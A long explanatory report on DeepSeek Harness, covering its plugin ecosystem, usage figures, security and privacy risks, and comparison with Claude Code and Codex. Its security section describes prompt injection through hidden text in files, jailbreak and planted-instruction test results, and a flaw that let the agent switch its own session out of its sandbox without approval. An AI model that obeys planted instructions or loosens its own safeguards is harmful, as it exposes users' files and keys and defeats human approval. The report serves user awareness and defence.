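On DeepSeek's product page, the "Community plugins" link leads to a GitHub page listing every project with the tag "dsh-plugin" (DSH is short for DeepSeek Harness). Anyone can add the tag to any project, and nobody checks it. 雷峰网's *DeepSeek Harness 的插件体验短板* (2026), an audit of the plugins as of August 25, found that DeepSeek's only guidance on listing a plugin was one sentence in each of two files, asking authors to add the tag. GitHub's default order favours projects with many stars, and the fourth result was a CV builder from 2020, six years before Harness.

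The audit also found that DeepSeek offered no plugin directory or search function, no table showing which plugin worked with which version, no digital signatures, no list of recommended plugins, and no channel for reporting a dangerous one.

Installing a plugin is easier than finding one. Until September, users had to type a command to install a plugin. Since version 0.2, as 智东西 reported at the time, they can enter a package's npm name in the plugin manager, which also shows where each plugin came from and lets them switch it off or remove it. But they need to know the package's name before they can install it this way.

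Authors also have to package their plugins in a specific format. Rotifer, a project that helps agents find and compare capabilities, describes it in an account of its own plugin. The package must contain a declaration that points to a short file listing the entries Harness should add to its configuration. An entry can load the author's code or just switch on a component that Harness already has. The package can be on npm or in a GitHub project.

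Volunteers have filled some of the gaps. The best-known effort is dsh-market, a plugin that adds a plugin shop to Harness, with search, screenshots and one-click installation. In late August it was the most downloaded plugin for Harness, with 159,327 downloads a week. That was about 24% as many as Harness's main package and more than ten times as many as the next most downloaded of some 60 plugins of the same kind.

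By October 21, Harness had an experimental "Discover" tab where users can connect an outside catalogue and install plugins from it, according to 智东西's *DeepSeek Harness不可错过的12款神器！还有崔添翼推荐的* (2026). The dsh-market catalogue works there, but a listing in it doesn't mean that DeepSeek has checked the plugin.

Outside directories offer some checking. HOL ranks Harness plugins by a trust score and scans them for security problems, though it warns that a scan guarantees nothing. In late November its three top-ranked plugins were all marked "Needs review", so users who picked from the top of the list would still have had to read the details.

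### Updates that break plugins

DeepSeek warned that changes to the plugin interfaces would break things, and they have. According to 快科技's *DeepSeek Harness插件系统被吐槽* (2026), an incompatible plugin can even crash Harness after an update and prevent it from starting. For people who use Harness at work, that is much worse than losing one function.

This complaint is fairly common. In early September, the PyPI page for *dshpkg*, an independent tool for checking plugins, reported that 12 popular plugins were failing to install or start on recent versions of Harness. A community catalogue on npm stopped updating on August 26, less than two weeks after the release. Users of DSH Better Sidebar, a plugin with about 4,400 stars that puts files, code and a terminal beside the conversation, have to pick the version that matches their version of Harness.

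Rotifer's developers first concluded that they should wait for the interfaces to settle, but then found a way around the problem. Their plugin consists of two configuration entries and four skill files, with no program code that runs inside Harness. One entry uses Harness's own component for loading skills. The other connects Harness to a separate Rotifer program through MCP (Model Context Protocol), an open standard for linking agents to outside tools. If DeepSeek changes its interfaces, it also has to update Harness's skill-loading and MCP components, so Rotifer's developers have little to repair. Better Sidebar couldn't work this way because its purpose is to change the screen.

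On November 7, Cui Tianyi told a developer who had complained about compatibility that the team was working on it and that an official marketplace would come. 快科技 argues that only DeepSeek can solve the problem for all plugins at once. That is partly right, since a marketplace run by DeepSeek could test each plugin against a new version before release, warn its developer, and hide plugin versions that no longer work. But somebody would still have to rewrite the plugins as long as the interfaces keep changing.

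### What DeepSeek has announced

DeepSeek first mentioned an official marketplace when it released version 0.2 on September 29. It also said it would gradually stabilize the plugin interfaces and make fewer changes that break existing plugins. In its November 5 announcement, DeepSeek repeated both plans and said it would also improve plugin security. DoNews reports that DeepSeek also invited start-ups and established companies to connect their products and services to Harness through plugins.

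凤凰网科技 describes DeepSeek's aim as making Harness "the operating system of the agent era". DeepSeek would supply the general functions, and outside authors would write plugins for particular professions, industries and personal tastes. The comparison fits Harness better than most programs with add-ons, because plugin authors can also replace the functions DeepSeek built.

The new part of the announcement was a support programme for plugin authors. DeepSeek wants to offer them tokens, technical exchange and promotion to try out new ideas and improve existing plugins. At the time, it was only collecting expressions of interest. The November 25 copy of Amplifying's index still listed the marketplace as planned, the interest form as open and the rules as pending, though its notes on the subject date from November 9.

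DeepSeek hasn't said how large the token grants will be, but a much smaller offer gives an idea of what they might buy. In September it gave eligible people who logged in to the new desktop app 6 yuan (about 90 cents) of credit. It estimated that this would cover around 122 million tokens of typical agent work at off-peak prices, nearly all of them cached input. At the same prices and mix of tokens, $100 would cover more than 13 billion tokens, which would cost DeepSeek perhaps $17 to serve, given its reported profit margin.

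Such a grant would help a student who wants to experiment. For most authors, though, the main burden is probably the time they spend repairing a plugin after every update and answering users' questions, since an agent can build a simple one in minutes. The reports mention neither cash payments nor a way for authors to sell their plugins. 虎嗅's *DeepSeek Harness 发布后，Agent 这门生意变了* (2026) argued in August that DeepSeek would gain influence over the industry only if the people building on Harness could earn money from it. Promotion in an official catalogue might help a company that already sells something, such as a legal database, but it does little for a hobbyist with a free paper reader.

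### What counts as one of the 35,000 plugins?

DeepSeek said there were about 35,000 third-party plugins but didn't say how it counted them. The figure probably comes from the GitHub tag or something close to it.

The tag was already growing fast enough to reach 35,000 projects by early November. 爱范儿's *网友把DeepSeek Harness玩成了赛博乐高，我们挑出了最有意思的11个插件* (2026) reported fewer than 300 tagged projects during pre-release testing of Harness, and more than 6,000 on August 17. Between those dates, 量子位's *DeepSeek Harness插件一夜燃爆GitHub* (2026) counted over 700, including virtual pets and a collection of 18 small games. There were more than 11,000 by August 25 and more than 13,000 in early September. Reaching 35,000 by early November would then take about 350 new projects a day, which is plausible for a program whose users were multiplying.

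A tagged project is not necessarily a plugin. When 雷峰网 examined the 11,000 tagged projects, the count fell with each stricter definition. A plugin registry had 2,143 entries, and fewer than 1,000 projects met the narrowest definition. Someone had reviewed the tagged projects one by one and published 1,883 rejections with reasons. Harness had no way to install 93% of the rejected projects.

雷峰网 checked 50 of the rejected projects at random and found only one with almost nothing in it. About three in ten were written in programming languages that can't be used for a Harness plugin. Others were different kinds of software, including five Windows launchers and several rival desktop apps. A couple contained finished plugins whose developers had never added the declaration that Harness looks for. A marketplace with a proper upload form would catch this easily fixed mistake immediately.

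If the August proportions still held in November, about 6,800 of the 35,000 would be in such a registry and around 3,000 would meet the narrowest definition. These are rough guesses, because the proportions may have improved as plugin authors learned the rules, or worsened as more people added the tag for publicity. If DeepSeek counted only installable plugins, their number must have grown about sixteenfold in ten weeks, which isn't impossible with an agent that writes plugins on request.

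凤凰网 reports that DeepSeek acknowledged that the plugins vary in complexity. They also vary in purpose. In the August registry, a little over half added abilities such as memory, image recognition or new tools, while about 40% were themes, pets, usage meters, plugin shops and similar extras. The three most downloaded plugins were all in this lighter group. The fourth was ModLens, which sends images to an outside service that describes them for a text-only model.

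As of August, very few plugin authors had changed the parts that make Harness unusual, even though DeepSeek's description of the product emphasizes the freedom to rebuild the agent. 雷峰网 searched the registry and GitHub's code for plugins that replaced the agent loop and found two. One had 438 downloads a week. The other wasn't on npm, and its author had replaced the loop only to be able to pause a task and resume it after a restart.

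### Have 60% of users built a plugin?

DeepSeek claimed that about 60% of active users had made or installed at least one third-party plugin. 刘 reported it that way on the evening of the announcement, as did TechNode's *DeepSeek plans official plugin marketplace as Harness daily users reach 1.54 million* (2026). Four days later, 凤凰网 misreported the claim in an article and its headline, saying that 60% had built a plugin themselves.

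If the 60% applies to daily users, it is about 924,000 people. If each of them had built a plugin, there would be 26 times as many as the 35,000 DeepSeek counted. Even if every counted plugin had a different author, those authors would be only 2.3% of daily users. Some people build plugins in creator mode and never publish them, so there may well be more builders than published authors. Still, nearly everyone in the 60% is probably there to install something.

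They may have installed something quite modest. A person who added a whale-themed background in August meets the definition, and so does someone whose only plugin is dsh-market. The figure also does not show whether people still use what they installed.

DeepSeek had also given a figure of 60% at the end of September, for people who "used" third-party plugins. If both figures are right, the share stayed about the same while the number of daily users grew 5.7-fold. That would be a little surprising, because the early users were mostly developers, who like to adjust their tools, while office workers would probably leave the program as it came. The plugin manager may have made up for the difference. Rounding could also hide a fall of several points, and the change of wording from "used" to "made or installed" could hide a larger one, since the new wording would include people who tried a plugin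 once and gave it up.

The reports also don't explain how DeepSeek arrived at the 60% figure. In August, 虎嗅 noted that Harness didn't send usage data to DeepSeek by default. Requests to the official API include descriptions of the available tools, so they would reveal a plugin that adds a tool but not one that changes only the colours. If DeepSeek relied on these requests alone, the true share would be higher than 60%. The figure could be more complete if DeepSeek has started collecting other data from the program.

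### The plugins DeepSeek showed

DeepSeek's announcement gave several community plugins as examples, and 凤凰网科技 describes four of them. These show what a useful plugin looks like better than the totals do.

The most elaborate plugin is a workbench for people who make videos and posts for social media. It collects ideas, helps write the script, designs a cover image and lays out the shots. A simpler design plugin turns a finished article into a web page, a set of picture cards or a cover. Another is for reading research papers and combines highlighting, translation and notes. All three adapt a general agent to a particular kind of work, which is the division of labour DeepSeek says it wants.

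The fourth plugin shows what is in the agent's context and how it changes during a task. It is probably dsh-context, which 智东西 described in October and Cui had recommended. Its charts show how many tokens come from the system prompt and from tool results, when Harness shortened the history, and roughly what the session has cost. This is useful to watch because repeated context adds up quickly. Plugins can also add to the cost. Rotifer's developers measured their own plugin's tool descriptions at 6,736 bytes, which Harness sends with every request while the plugin is connected. Few developers publish this figure, but an official marketplace could require it.

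DeepSeek chose these, so they are presumably among the best of the 35,000. The other examples 智东西 picked out in October include a browser plugin that clicks buttons and fills in forms, and a planning plugin that saves the agent's progress to files so it can continue after an interruption. Several of these projects existed before Harness and had added support for it.

### The catalogues for Claude Code and Codex

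Anthropic already runs an official plugin catalogue for Claude Code, as DeepSeek plans to do for Harness. 雷峰网 counted 2,282 plugins in Anthropic's catalogue in August. The Harness registry, a fairer comparison than the 11,000 tagged projects, was about the same size at the time, with 2,143 plugins. Their contents were also similar. By the same classification, 55.0% of the Claude Code plugins added abilities and 40.2% were shops, meters, themes and other extras, so an official catalogue evidently doesn't stop authors from writing plugins to organize other plugins.

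Authors can also distribute Claude Code plugins without listing them in Anthropic's catalogue. Upstash, which sells hosted databases, tells its customers to type one command that adds its GitHub project to Claude Code as a marketplace and another that installs the Upstash plugin from it. Anthropic's catalogue is therefore one source among many, and DeepSeek's would be too if DeepSeek kept the Discover tab open to outside catalogues.

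The same Upstash project also works as a plugin for OpenAI's Codex, the code editor Cursor and Harness, because the companies' plugin formats overlap. All of these programs can load skills, and any model can read a skill that explains how to query a database. Rotifer likewise keeps one folder for Harness, Claude Code, Cursor and two other agents, because separate copies would gradually become inconsistent.

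### Would a marketplace keep people on Harness?

凤凰网 argues that the contest with OpenAI and Anthropic is moving from models to the software around them. The reasoning comes from phones, where users choose a platform for its apps, developers choose it for its users, and after a few years neither group wants to switch. Harness already has enough daily users, 1.54 million, to make writing plugins for it worthwhile.

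The comparison with phones is weak in one respect, because a phone maker can decide which apps run on its phones, while the open licence lets a rival run the same plugins in its own copy of Harness. The outside catalogues would work there too, so even users who always search for plugins in one place need not do so through DeepSeek. An official marketplace would still have the advantage of being the default.

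How easily an author can leave depends on the plugin. Upstash and Rotifer lose nothing by supporting five agents at once. Better Sidebar's author built a new workspace for thousands of users from Harness's own interface parts, and would have to start almost from scratch for Claude Code. Users can't get plugins like this elsewhere, which gives them a reason to stay.

DeepSeek's frequent changes currently push authors towards portable plugins. Rotifer's developers chose skills and MCP because code written for Harness might break within days. Stable interfaces, which are also part of the plan, would make deeper plugins less risky to build and could do more to keep authors than the marketplace itself. They are also harder to deliver, because the Harness team would have to stop changing things it still considers unfinished. 虎嗅 adds that the more a plugin is allowed to change, the more work it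 takes to review, test and keep compatible. DeepSeek would take on much of that work by running an official catalogue.

There isn't much evidence yet that users need a marketplace to stay. By the end of September, DeepSeek was already describing Harness as the most popular coding agent among users of its API, by measures such as daily users and sessions. The number of users then grew more than fivefold with only a GitHub tag and volunteers' catalogues for finding plugins. Better search would save people time, but DeepSeek hasn't published figures on how many people leave, so it's impossible to judge whether better search would change how long they keep using Harness.

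Keeping users in Harness would not always bring DeepSeek revenue either. The August registry contained 69 plugins for connecting other models. The most popular, with around 6,000 downloads a week each, let people use their existing Codex, Claude, Grok or Kimi subscriptions inside Harness. DeepSeek will have to decide whether its own marketplace should list these plugins. If it does, it will help customers send their tokens to competitors. If it refuses, users can still install them from dsh-market, and DeepSeek will lose some of the openness that, in 虎嗅's view, attracted people to Harness.

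## What are the security and privacy risks?

Plugins from any source run on the user's own computer, inside a program that can already open the user's files. The agent can also run commands there. DeepSeek's *Safe Use Policy* warns that this "introduces unique security risks" and recommends running Harness in a virtual machine (a simulated computer with separate files) or a container, which is a lighter version of the same idea. A programmer may well do that, but someone who installed the desktop app to tidy up spreadsheets almost certainly won't, so for most people safety depends on what the program does by default.

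### Plugins with the user's rights

A Harness plugin becomes part of the program and can do whatever the program can, unlike a phone app, which needs permission to use the camera or the contacts. The PyPI page for dshpkg, the independent plugin checker, describes plugins as arbitrary code running with "your session, your keys, and your files". A plugin that adds a whale-themed background could therefore also copy the user's contracts to a stranger's server. A careless author can also do harm accidentally, for instance by including passwords in an automatic error report.

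In late August, 雷峰网 wrote a small test plugin and installed it in Harness. The agent's read-only setting, which is stricter than the default, didn't restrict the plugin, so the plugin could read the user's API key. Anyone with that key can spend the owner's balance. According to the cloud company Atlas Cloud, Harness keeps keys in a separate file and includes only a reference to them in the ordinary settings. This protects people who share their settings file, but it doesn't stop a plugin on the same machine from reading the keys. Adding another permission level wouldn't necessarily help, because Harness loads plugins into the same program that enforces the permissions.

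The main protection is to choose carefully before installing anything. DeepSeek advises users to install only reviewed plugins, skills, MCP servers and other required packages from trusted sources. This advice is sensible but hard to follow, because most office workers can't read code and even the simple timer in DeepSeek's demonstration includes a 638-line file. Automatic scans such as HOL's help only a little. DeepSeek's plan to improve plugin security alongside its marketplace would matter most to users who can't check plugins themselves.

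Rotifer's plugin contains no program code, and Rotifer argues that this also makes it safer because there is no behaviour to audit. That is true of the package itself, but the package starts a separate Rotifer program on the user's machine, and that program does have behaviour to audit. Rotifer names an exact version of the program, which users can inspect first, and limits it to ten tools, none of which can publish anything or sign in on the user's behalf. These are good precautions, but users still have to trust the program. The package also includes four skill files that give the model instructions, and a dishonest author could use such a file to mislead an agent without writing any code.

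No report of a confirmed malicious Harness plugin has turned up so far. This is only mildly reassuring, because a plugin that quietly copied files might go unnoticed for a long time.

### Text that misleads the agent

A model receives both the user's instructions and the material it is working on as text, and it can confuse the two. For example, an invoice from outside the company, saved in the sales folder, might contain a line in tiny white letters telling the agent to send every file in the folder to a certain address. The user wouldn't notice the line, but the agent would read it and might obey. Security researchers call this prompt injection. DeepSeek acknowledges in its policy that the agent sometimes carries out commands embedded in content, even when they conflict with its task.

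Nobody can reliably filter out text that misleads an agent. The practical protection is to limit what a misled agent can reach and to have a person approve any action with serious consequences.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has measured how often DeepSeek's older models followed planted instructions. *DeepSeek AI Statistics 2026* (Elad, 2025) summarizes CAISI's report of September 30, 2025, which compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. Agents built on R1-0528, which CAISI considered DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times as likely as the US frontier models to follow malicious instructions.

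The ratio alone doesn't show how often the attacks worked. A twelvefold increase could be from 0.5% to 6% or from 5% to 60%, and the difference matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to let an agent read their e-mail.

In the same report, CAISI also tested a common jailbreaking technique, which is a way to get around a model's safety training. R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. This result is better known, but the attacker in these tests is the user, so an honest Harness user has more reason to worry about the twelvefold figure.

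Both results are also old. R1-0528 is several releases older than V4.1 Flash, the model most Harness users probably have. CAISI published another evaluation, of V4 Pro, on May 1, 2026, but the results Elad reports from it include no new rate for planted instructions. They measure ability, and put V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier in cybersecurity, programming, mathematics and reasoning. So the published results don't show that V4.1 Flash is twelve times worse than its current rivals, or that DeepSeek has solved the problem. CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China in AI. That doesn't make its measurements wrong, but it is a reason to want its tests repeated independently.

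The harness affects safety too. Quasa's *DeepSeek V4 Pro Safety Depends on the Agent Harness* (2026) describes a study called AgentS4D, which ran 328 test cases, each with a planted risk, on every combination of four harnesses and five models, including V4 Pro, for a total of 6,560 runs. Quasa concludes that companies should assess the model and harness together, because knowing the model isn't enough to predict how safely an agent will behave. The study dates from July, before DeepSeek released Harness, so it didn't test the combination that most Harness users have.

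### Damage by mistake

An agent can also ruin files when nobody is attacking it. If a user asks it to remove duplicates from the sales folder, it may treat two versions of the March spreadsheet as identical and delete the corrected one.

Restricting the agent to one folder protects the rest of the computer but not the files in that folder, which are usually the ones the user cares about at the time. The simplest remedy is to work on a copy. Programmers generally have software that stores earlier versions of every file, so they can undo a bad change in a few minutes. Many office workers don't, and the desktop app probably brought in a lot of them. DeepSeek recommends splitting a complicated job into small, separate operations, so that one wrong command affects less and the user notices it sooner. But the user then loses some of the convenience of an agent that can work alone for an hour.

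### What the default settings cover

Harness starts with some protection switched on. The table describes the defaults in the documentation for the August release.

| Protection | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace permission and sandbox | Limits the agent's changes to the workspace and temporary folders | Reading other files, using the network, damaging the workspace |
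| Approval prompts | Ask the user when a command needs more access than the session has | Everything the session already allows |
| Session log | Records what the model received and did | Prevents nothing, and misses what a plugin does on its own |

The default setting, workspace-write, still appears in the current interface on DeepSeek's product page. As its name suggests, it limits where the agent can write, but it does not limit what the agent can read or its network access. The Hacker News' *DeepSeek Harness Flaw Let AI Agents Disable Their Own File Sandbox* (2026) quotes the project's own reference, which says that "reads and network access are not confined". Verdent's installation guide adds that the agent can also see which other programs are running, and warns users not to treat their choice of folder as a security boundary.

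So an agent that has read a planted instruction could open a tax return in another folder and send it to a stranger without writing any files outside the workspace. On these defaults, no approval prompt would appear. OpenAI says that in Codex's comparable mode, the agent asks before it uses the internet.

More prompts alone wouldn't solve the problem, because people stop reading them. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) describes a survey of 203 people who use coding agents. Even among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% said they often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. This figure reflects self-reported habits, not accidents.

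DeepSeek's automatic approval review, an official plugin that DeepSeek marks as experimental, may be an attempt to deal with this. OpenAI has a similar function that reviews an agent's requests for more access in place of the user, and OpenAI warns that it can make mistakes. If DeepSeek's version also relies on a model, text that misled the agent might mislead the reviewer too.

All of these protections come from plugins, so other plugins can replace them, which can make Harness safer. Tensorlake offers a plugin that turns off the built-in sandbox and runs the agent's commands in Tensorlake's own sandbox, without copying the user's API keys. 虎嗅 gives the example of an insurance company whose IT department rejects an agent for analysing claims because real customer data would end up in the supplier's public cloud. With Harness, the insurer could move the sandbox into its private network, connect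 it to its own access controls and audit system, and keep the rest of the agent.

A harmful plugin could use the same freedom to replace the sandbox with one that restricts nothing. Unlike the insurer, a person at home has no IT department to check what they install and has only the plugin's description to rely on.

### The sandbox flaw in August

Harness had a serious security flaw in its first two weeks. The browser page controls the program through a local interface, which had no login. DeepSeek meant the interface to accept requests only from the same computer, but it checked this using a detail that an outsider could fake.

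On August 25, 凤凰网科技 reported a warning from the Chinese security company Qi An Xin, which rated the danger at 9.8 out of 10. If the owner had exposed the interface to the internet, an attacker without an API key could run commands on the machine, steal data and install a back door. A working demonstration of the attack was already public, though Qi An Xin had not yet seen any real attacks. Attackers probably could not reach most home users, because Harness blocked attempts to open the interface to the whole network. To expose it, an owner had to forward the connection, for example through a tunnel.

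The agent was already past that barrier. The security firm OX Research found that the agent could use the interface to switch its own session to danger-full-access, the setting with no sandbox and no approval prompts. This took a single command on a default installation. Harness asked for approval only when a command requested extra access, and this command changed the session's setting instead.

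OX tested the escape by ordering two sessions with the same default settings to write to a folder outside the workspace. The write succeeded in the session that had changed its setting, and the sandbox blocked it in the other. An attacker would still have needed to get the agent to read a planted instruction, such as a line in a downloaded file.

DeepSeek fixed the flaw on August 27, two days after the public warning. VulnCheck's *DeepSeek Harness < 0.1.2-alpha.1 Authentication Bypass via Host Header Spoofing*, published on September 8, lists it as CVE-2026-82533 and rates it 9.4. The Hacker News gives the first fixed release on npm as 0.1.2-alpha.2, one alpha later than VulnCheck's title indicates, but up-to-date copies have the fix either way. The desktop app officially came out a month after the fix, so people who have used only that app have never run a version with the flaw.

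The flaw also let anyone who reached the interface download the stored conversations. A session log can contain the text of every file the agent has read.

### Where the data goes

Harness can store sessions on the user's computer, in text files or a small database. 虎嗅 found that general usage reporting was off by default in August, and that anyone who switched it on could choose where the reports went. It concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to call Harness a pipeline for training data.

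Even when the agent is installed locally, the model's provider receives whatever it reads, because that becomes part of the model's context. Documents stay local only if the model also runs on the user's own machines and no other tool or plugin sends them out.

Harness also uploaded session logs by default for users of the official API. On October 6, voluntas (2026) called that default rather scary in *DeepSeek Harness を fork して使っている話*, which describes the changes that the Japanese company Shiguredo made to its own copy of the program, including turning off the uploads.

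*DeepSeek Harness Blamed for $1M Crypto Theft After Uploading Session Logs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an official plugin attaches up to 8 MiB of session-log data to every request to the model. That is enough for roughly two million tokens of English text, so one request could hold the 300-step session described earlier several times over. A security researcher known as ScarletKc read the code of version 0.2.2-rc.5, watched its network traffic, and found that the uploads contained conversations, system prompts, the contents of files the agent had read, the results of commands, and information about the project's folders.

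This doesn't necessarily contradict 虎嗅's finding, because the log upload is separate from general usage reporting, and DeepSeek may have added it after August. It does weaken 虎嗅's conclusion. Much of the uploaded text reaches the official API anyway in the context, so the upload probably reveals few additional documents. But DeepSeek receives the session as an orderly record, which would be much easier to study than a series of overlapping requests. Other harnesses don't send this record, which makes data a more plausible reason for giving Harness away. There is still no proof here that DeepSeek trains its models on the logs.

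Users can switch the upload off, but only if they know it exists. If someone turns it off before a confidential job and on again afterwards, the upload resumes from where it stopped, so it can include the confidential work. With the official API, turning the upload off doesn't keep a file private once the agent has read it.

The upload became a public controversy in late November. On November 29, 0xAA, the founder of the online school WTF Academy, described an investigation into the theft of a friend's cryptocurrency. The victim, who posts as Lee, had kept a wallet's private key in an ordinary text file that Harness had processed. Anyone with the key to a wallet can take the money in it. Lee first put the loss at about $500,000 from 15 to 20 wallets, and later at nearly $1 million.

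Lee suspects the log upload, but Faisal stresses that nobody has shown the key left the computer that way, and DeepSeek hadn't commented by December 3. Even if the key reached DeepSeek's servers, somebody would still have had to find and use it. Other programs on the computer, including any Harness plugin Lee had installed, may also have been able to read an unprotected text file. The case is weak evidence against DeepSeek, but a good reason to keep such keys out of an agent's workspace. Keeping them off the agent's computer altogether is safer still, because the default sandbox doesn't restrict reading. People who have already let an agent read a password or key should replace it.

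### Government restrictions

Several governments restricted DeepSeek in early 2025, when its chatbot suddenly became popular. They mostly cited the way the company handled data. Elad still listed these measures in May 2026:

| Where | Date in 2025 | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | January 30 | The data protection authority ordered limits on processing Italian users' data |
| United States | January | NASA blocked DeepSeek from its systems and employees' devices, and the Navy banned it from work and personal devices |
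| Taiwan | February 3 | Government departments may not use DeepSeek |
| Australia | February 4 | Government bodies must prevent the use of DeepSeek products and remove existing copies |
| South Korea | February 5 | The trade and industry ministry temporarily barred DeepSeek from employees' devices |

The ministry called the Korean ban temporary, so it may have ended since. Texas opened an investigation into DeepSeek's privacy practices in February 2025. As of May 2026, the United States hadn't banned DeepSeek for ordinary consumers.

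All these measures predate Harness, and how they apply to it depends on their wording. Australia's order covers DeepSeek's products in general, so a civil servant there presumably can't install Harness even to use it with an American model. Whether a rule about personal data like Italy's applies depends more on where the requests go. An office that used Harness only with a model on its own servers could avoid sending its documents to DeepSeek, while an office that avoided Harness but connected Codex to DeepSeek's official API could send the company everything its agents read.

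## How does Harness compare with Claude Code and Codex?

Harness competes with Claude Code and Codex for people who want an agent to do their work. Companies can also build their own agents on it, and some commentators think this makes it a mistake to compare Harness with the other two.

### Are they rivals at all?

Press reports compare Harness with different products. Bloomberg's story in Deccan Chronicle describes it as part of DeepSeek's continuing challenge to Anthropic and OpenAI. TechNode presents it as a competitor to Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. In an August essay, 虎嗅 tells readers never to compare it with Claude Code.

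The essay compares Harness to Unreal Engine, which Epic Games makes and other studios use to build games. Epic also publishes a small shooting game called Lyra to show those studios how the engine's parts fit together. Lyra would lose to Epic's hit game Fortnite in any review, but that wouldn't make the engine worthless. The essay describes the programming agent in Harness as the same kind of sample. The customers who matter, according to the essay, are IT departments, plugin developers and companies that build agents. Ordinary people might one day use a product built on Harness without hearing its name.

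This view was reasonable on August 19, when Harness was a developer preview that people started from a terminal, but it fits less well now. DeepSeek has since released a desktop app for people who want a sales report and don't care that the chat window is a plugin. The company also compares Harness with other coding agents when it calls Harness the most popular one among users of DeepSeek's API. The essay accepts that testers can fairly compare the programming mode with Claude Code, as long as they don't judge the whole platform by the result.

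The American products have moved towards office work too. 虎嗅's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026) describes how Anthropic expanded from Claude Code to Cowork, while OpenAI merged Codex into ChatGPT. In the July merger, OpenAI moved the separate Codex app into ChatGPT's desktop app and added ChatGPT Work, an agent for research, documents and other general tasks. So Harness does in one program what each American company sells under two names. The boundary between the two names is unclear, though. 字母榜's *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026) points out that Codex and ChatGPT Work can both read files, use tools and run long tasks, and that users were asking which one to open.

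OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that by June, about 20% of Codex's weekly users were knowledge workers outside software development, and that their number was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers. They mostly made reports, spreadsheets, presentations and contracts. DeepSeek advertises Harness for making nearly the same things, so the two products compete for these users.

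Usage habits are harder to compare. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports from OpenAI's records that 26.6% of Codex users use skills, which Harness also supports. DeepSeek says 60% of Harness users have made or installed a plugin, but that figure includes themes and plugins that people tried only once. The paper also reports that more than 10% of Codex users run three or more agents at once at some point each week. The Harness team designed its super-agent for people like these.

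### Who has more users?

OpenAI's agents have more users than Harness, though the published figures don't show by how much. In October, Codex and ChatGPT Work together had more than 40 million weekly users, according to 机器之心's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026).

| What the count covers | Date in 2026 | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, weekly | June 2 | over 5 million |
| Codex and ChatGPT Work | July 21 | 10 million |
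| Codex and ChatGPT Work, weekly | August | about 20 million |
| Codex and ChatGPT Work, weekly | October 17 | over 40 million |
| Harness on the official API, daily | November 4 | 1.54 million |

Forty million is about 26 times 1.54 million, but the larger figure is for weekly users and the smaller is for daily users, and many weekly users don't use the product every day.

OpenAI's 40 million weekly users mean an average of at least 5.7 million daily users, because each of them is active on at least one of the seven days. That minimum is 3.7 times the Harness figure. The Harness figure leaves out people who don't use the official API, but there would have to be more than four million of them a day to close the gap, and they are probably a minority of Harness users.

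It is uncertain whether Codex alone has more daily users than Harness. OpenAI's last separate figure for Codex was 5 million weekly users in June, which could mean anything from 0.7 million to 5 million a day. After that it published only combined figures. In July, 字母榜 complained that OpenAI hadn't explained what a person had to do to count as active, or over what period. Other reports treat the figures as weekly. The missing definition matters more now that Codex is part of ChatGPT, which had more than 900 million weekly users according to 鲍's *OpenAI智能体用户突破1000万，ChatGPT Work发布后需求翻倍*. If one accidental click is enough to count as active, the 40 million includes a lot of people who have never given an agent a real task.

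There appears to be no official user count for Claude Code. 虎嗅's *被骂了一年的Codex，怎么突然爆了？* (2026) reports that Codex had about 600,000 weekly users at the start of the year and fewer than a million in the first quarter, less than 25% of Claude Code's total. Claude Code would therefore have had more than 2.4 million users if Codex had 600,000, or more than 4 million if Codex had close to a million. These figures are second-hand and predate most of the year's growth.

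Anthropic reveals more about money. In *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, a report on the company's October filing for a stock-market listing, Franzen (2026) puts revenue at $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, with more than 1,900 customers that had each brought in at least $1 million over twelve months. One such customer could be a company with ten thousand programmers, so we can infer little about the number of users from the number of customers.

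Claude Code's annualized revenue rose from about $2.5 billion in February to more than $14 billion in June, according to 虎嗅's August article on Codex. The highest estimate for Harness, $1.5 billion a year at November's volume, is about a ninth of the June figure. Claude Code is clearly the larger business, but Anthropic's models cost far more per token, so it could earn nine times as much without having nine times as many users.

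Harness is growing faster in percentage terms. Its daily users rose by 259% in the four weeks to November 4. The outside tracker TickerTrends estimated growth of 20.8% for Codex and 5.2% for Claude Code in the four weeks to August 10. But Harness started from a much smaller base. Its 259% rise amounted to about 1.1 million daily users, while OpenAI's two agents gained some 20 million weekly users in the eight weeks to mid-October.

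### How open are they?

DeepSeek publishes all of the Harness code under the MIT licence. OpenAI publishes the code of Codex's command-line program under the similarly permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but not the code of the ChatGPT desktop app that now contains Codex. Claude Code is proprietary. A company that wants to inspect an agent's permission checks before giving it access to customer data can read the code of Harness or command-line Codex. With Claude Code, the company has to rely more on Anthropic's documentation and its own tests.

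Harness and Codex are both open source, so a company can modify either one. Harness is easier to modify because nearly all its parts are replaceable plugins, while a developer who changes Codex's source has to carry those changes over to each new version. This advantage is smaller as long as DeepSeek's updates keep breaking plugins.

Users can connect other companies' models to all three tools, but doing so takes less effort in Harness. According to 虎嗅's essay, connecting an outside model to Claude Code or Codex usually means editing configuration files, environment variables or proxy rules, and each tool has its own format. The problem is common enough that someone wrote a separate app, CC Switch, to manage it. In Harness, the user picks a provider on the settings page and enters a key.

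This may save a programmer an hour. An office worker would probably never edit a configuration file, so most people use Codex and Claude Code with the models OpenAI and Anthropic supply.

### What do they cost?

Harness users on the official API pay for each token, while individuals mostly use Codex and Claude Code through monthly subscriptions. ChatGPT Plus and Claude Pro both launched in 2023 at $20 a month, and OpenAI and Anthropic later introduced plans for heavy users costing up to $200 a month.

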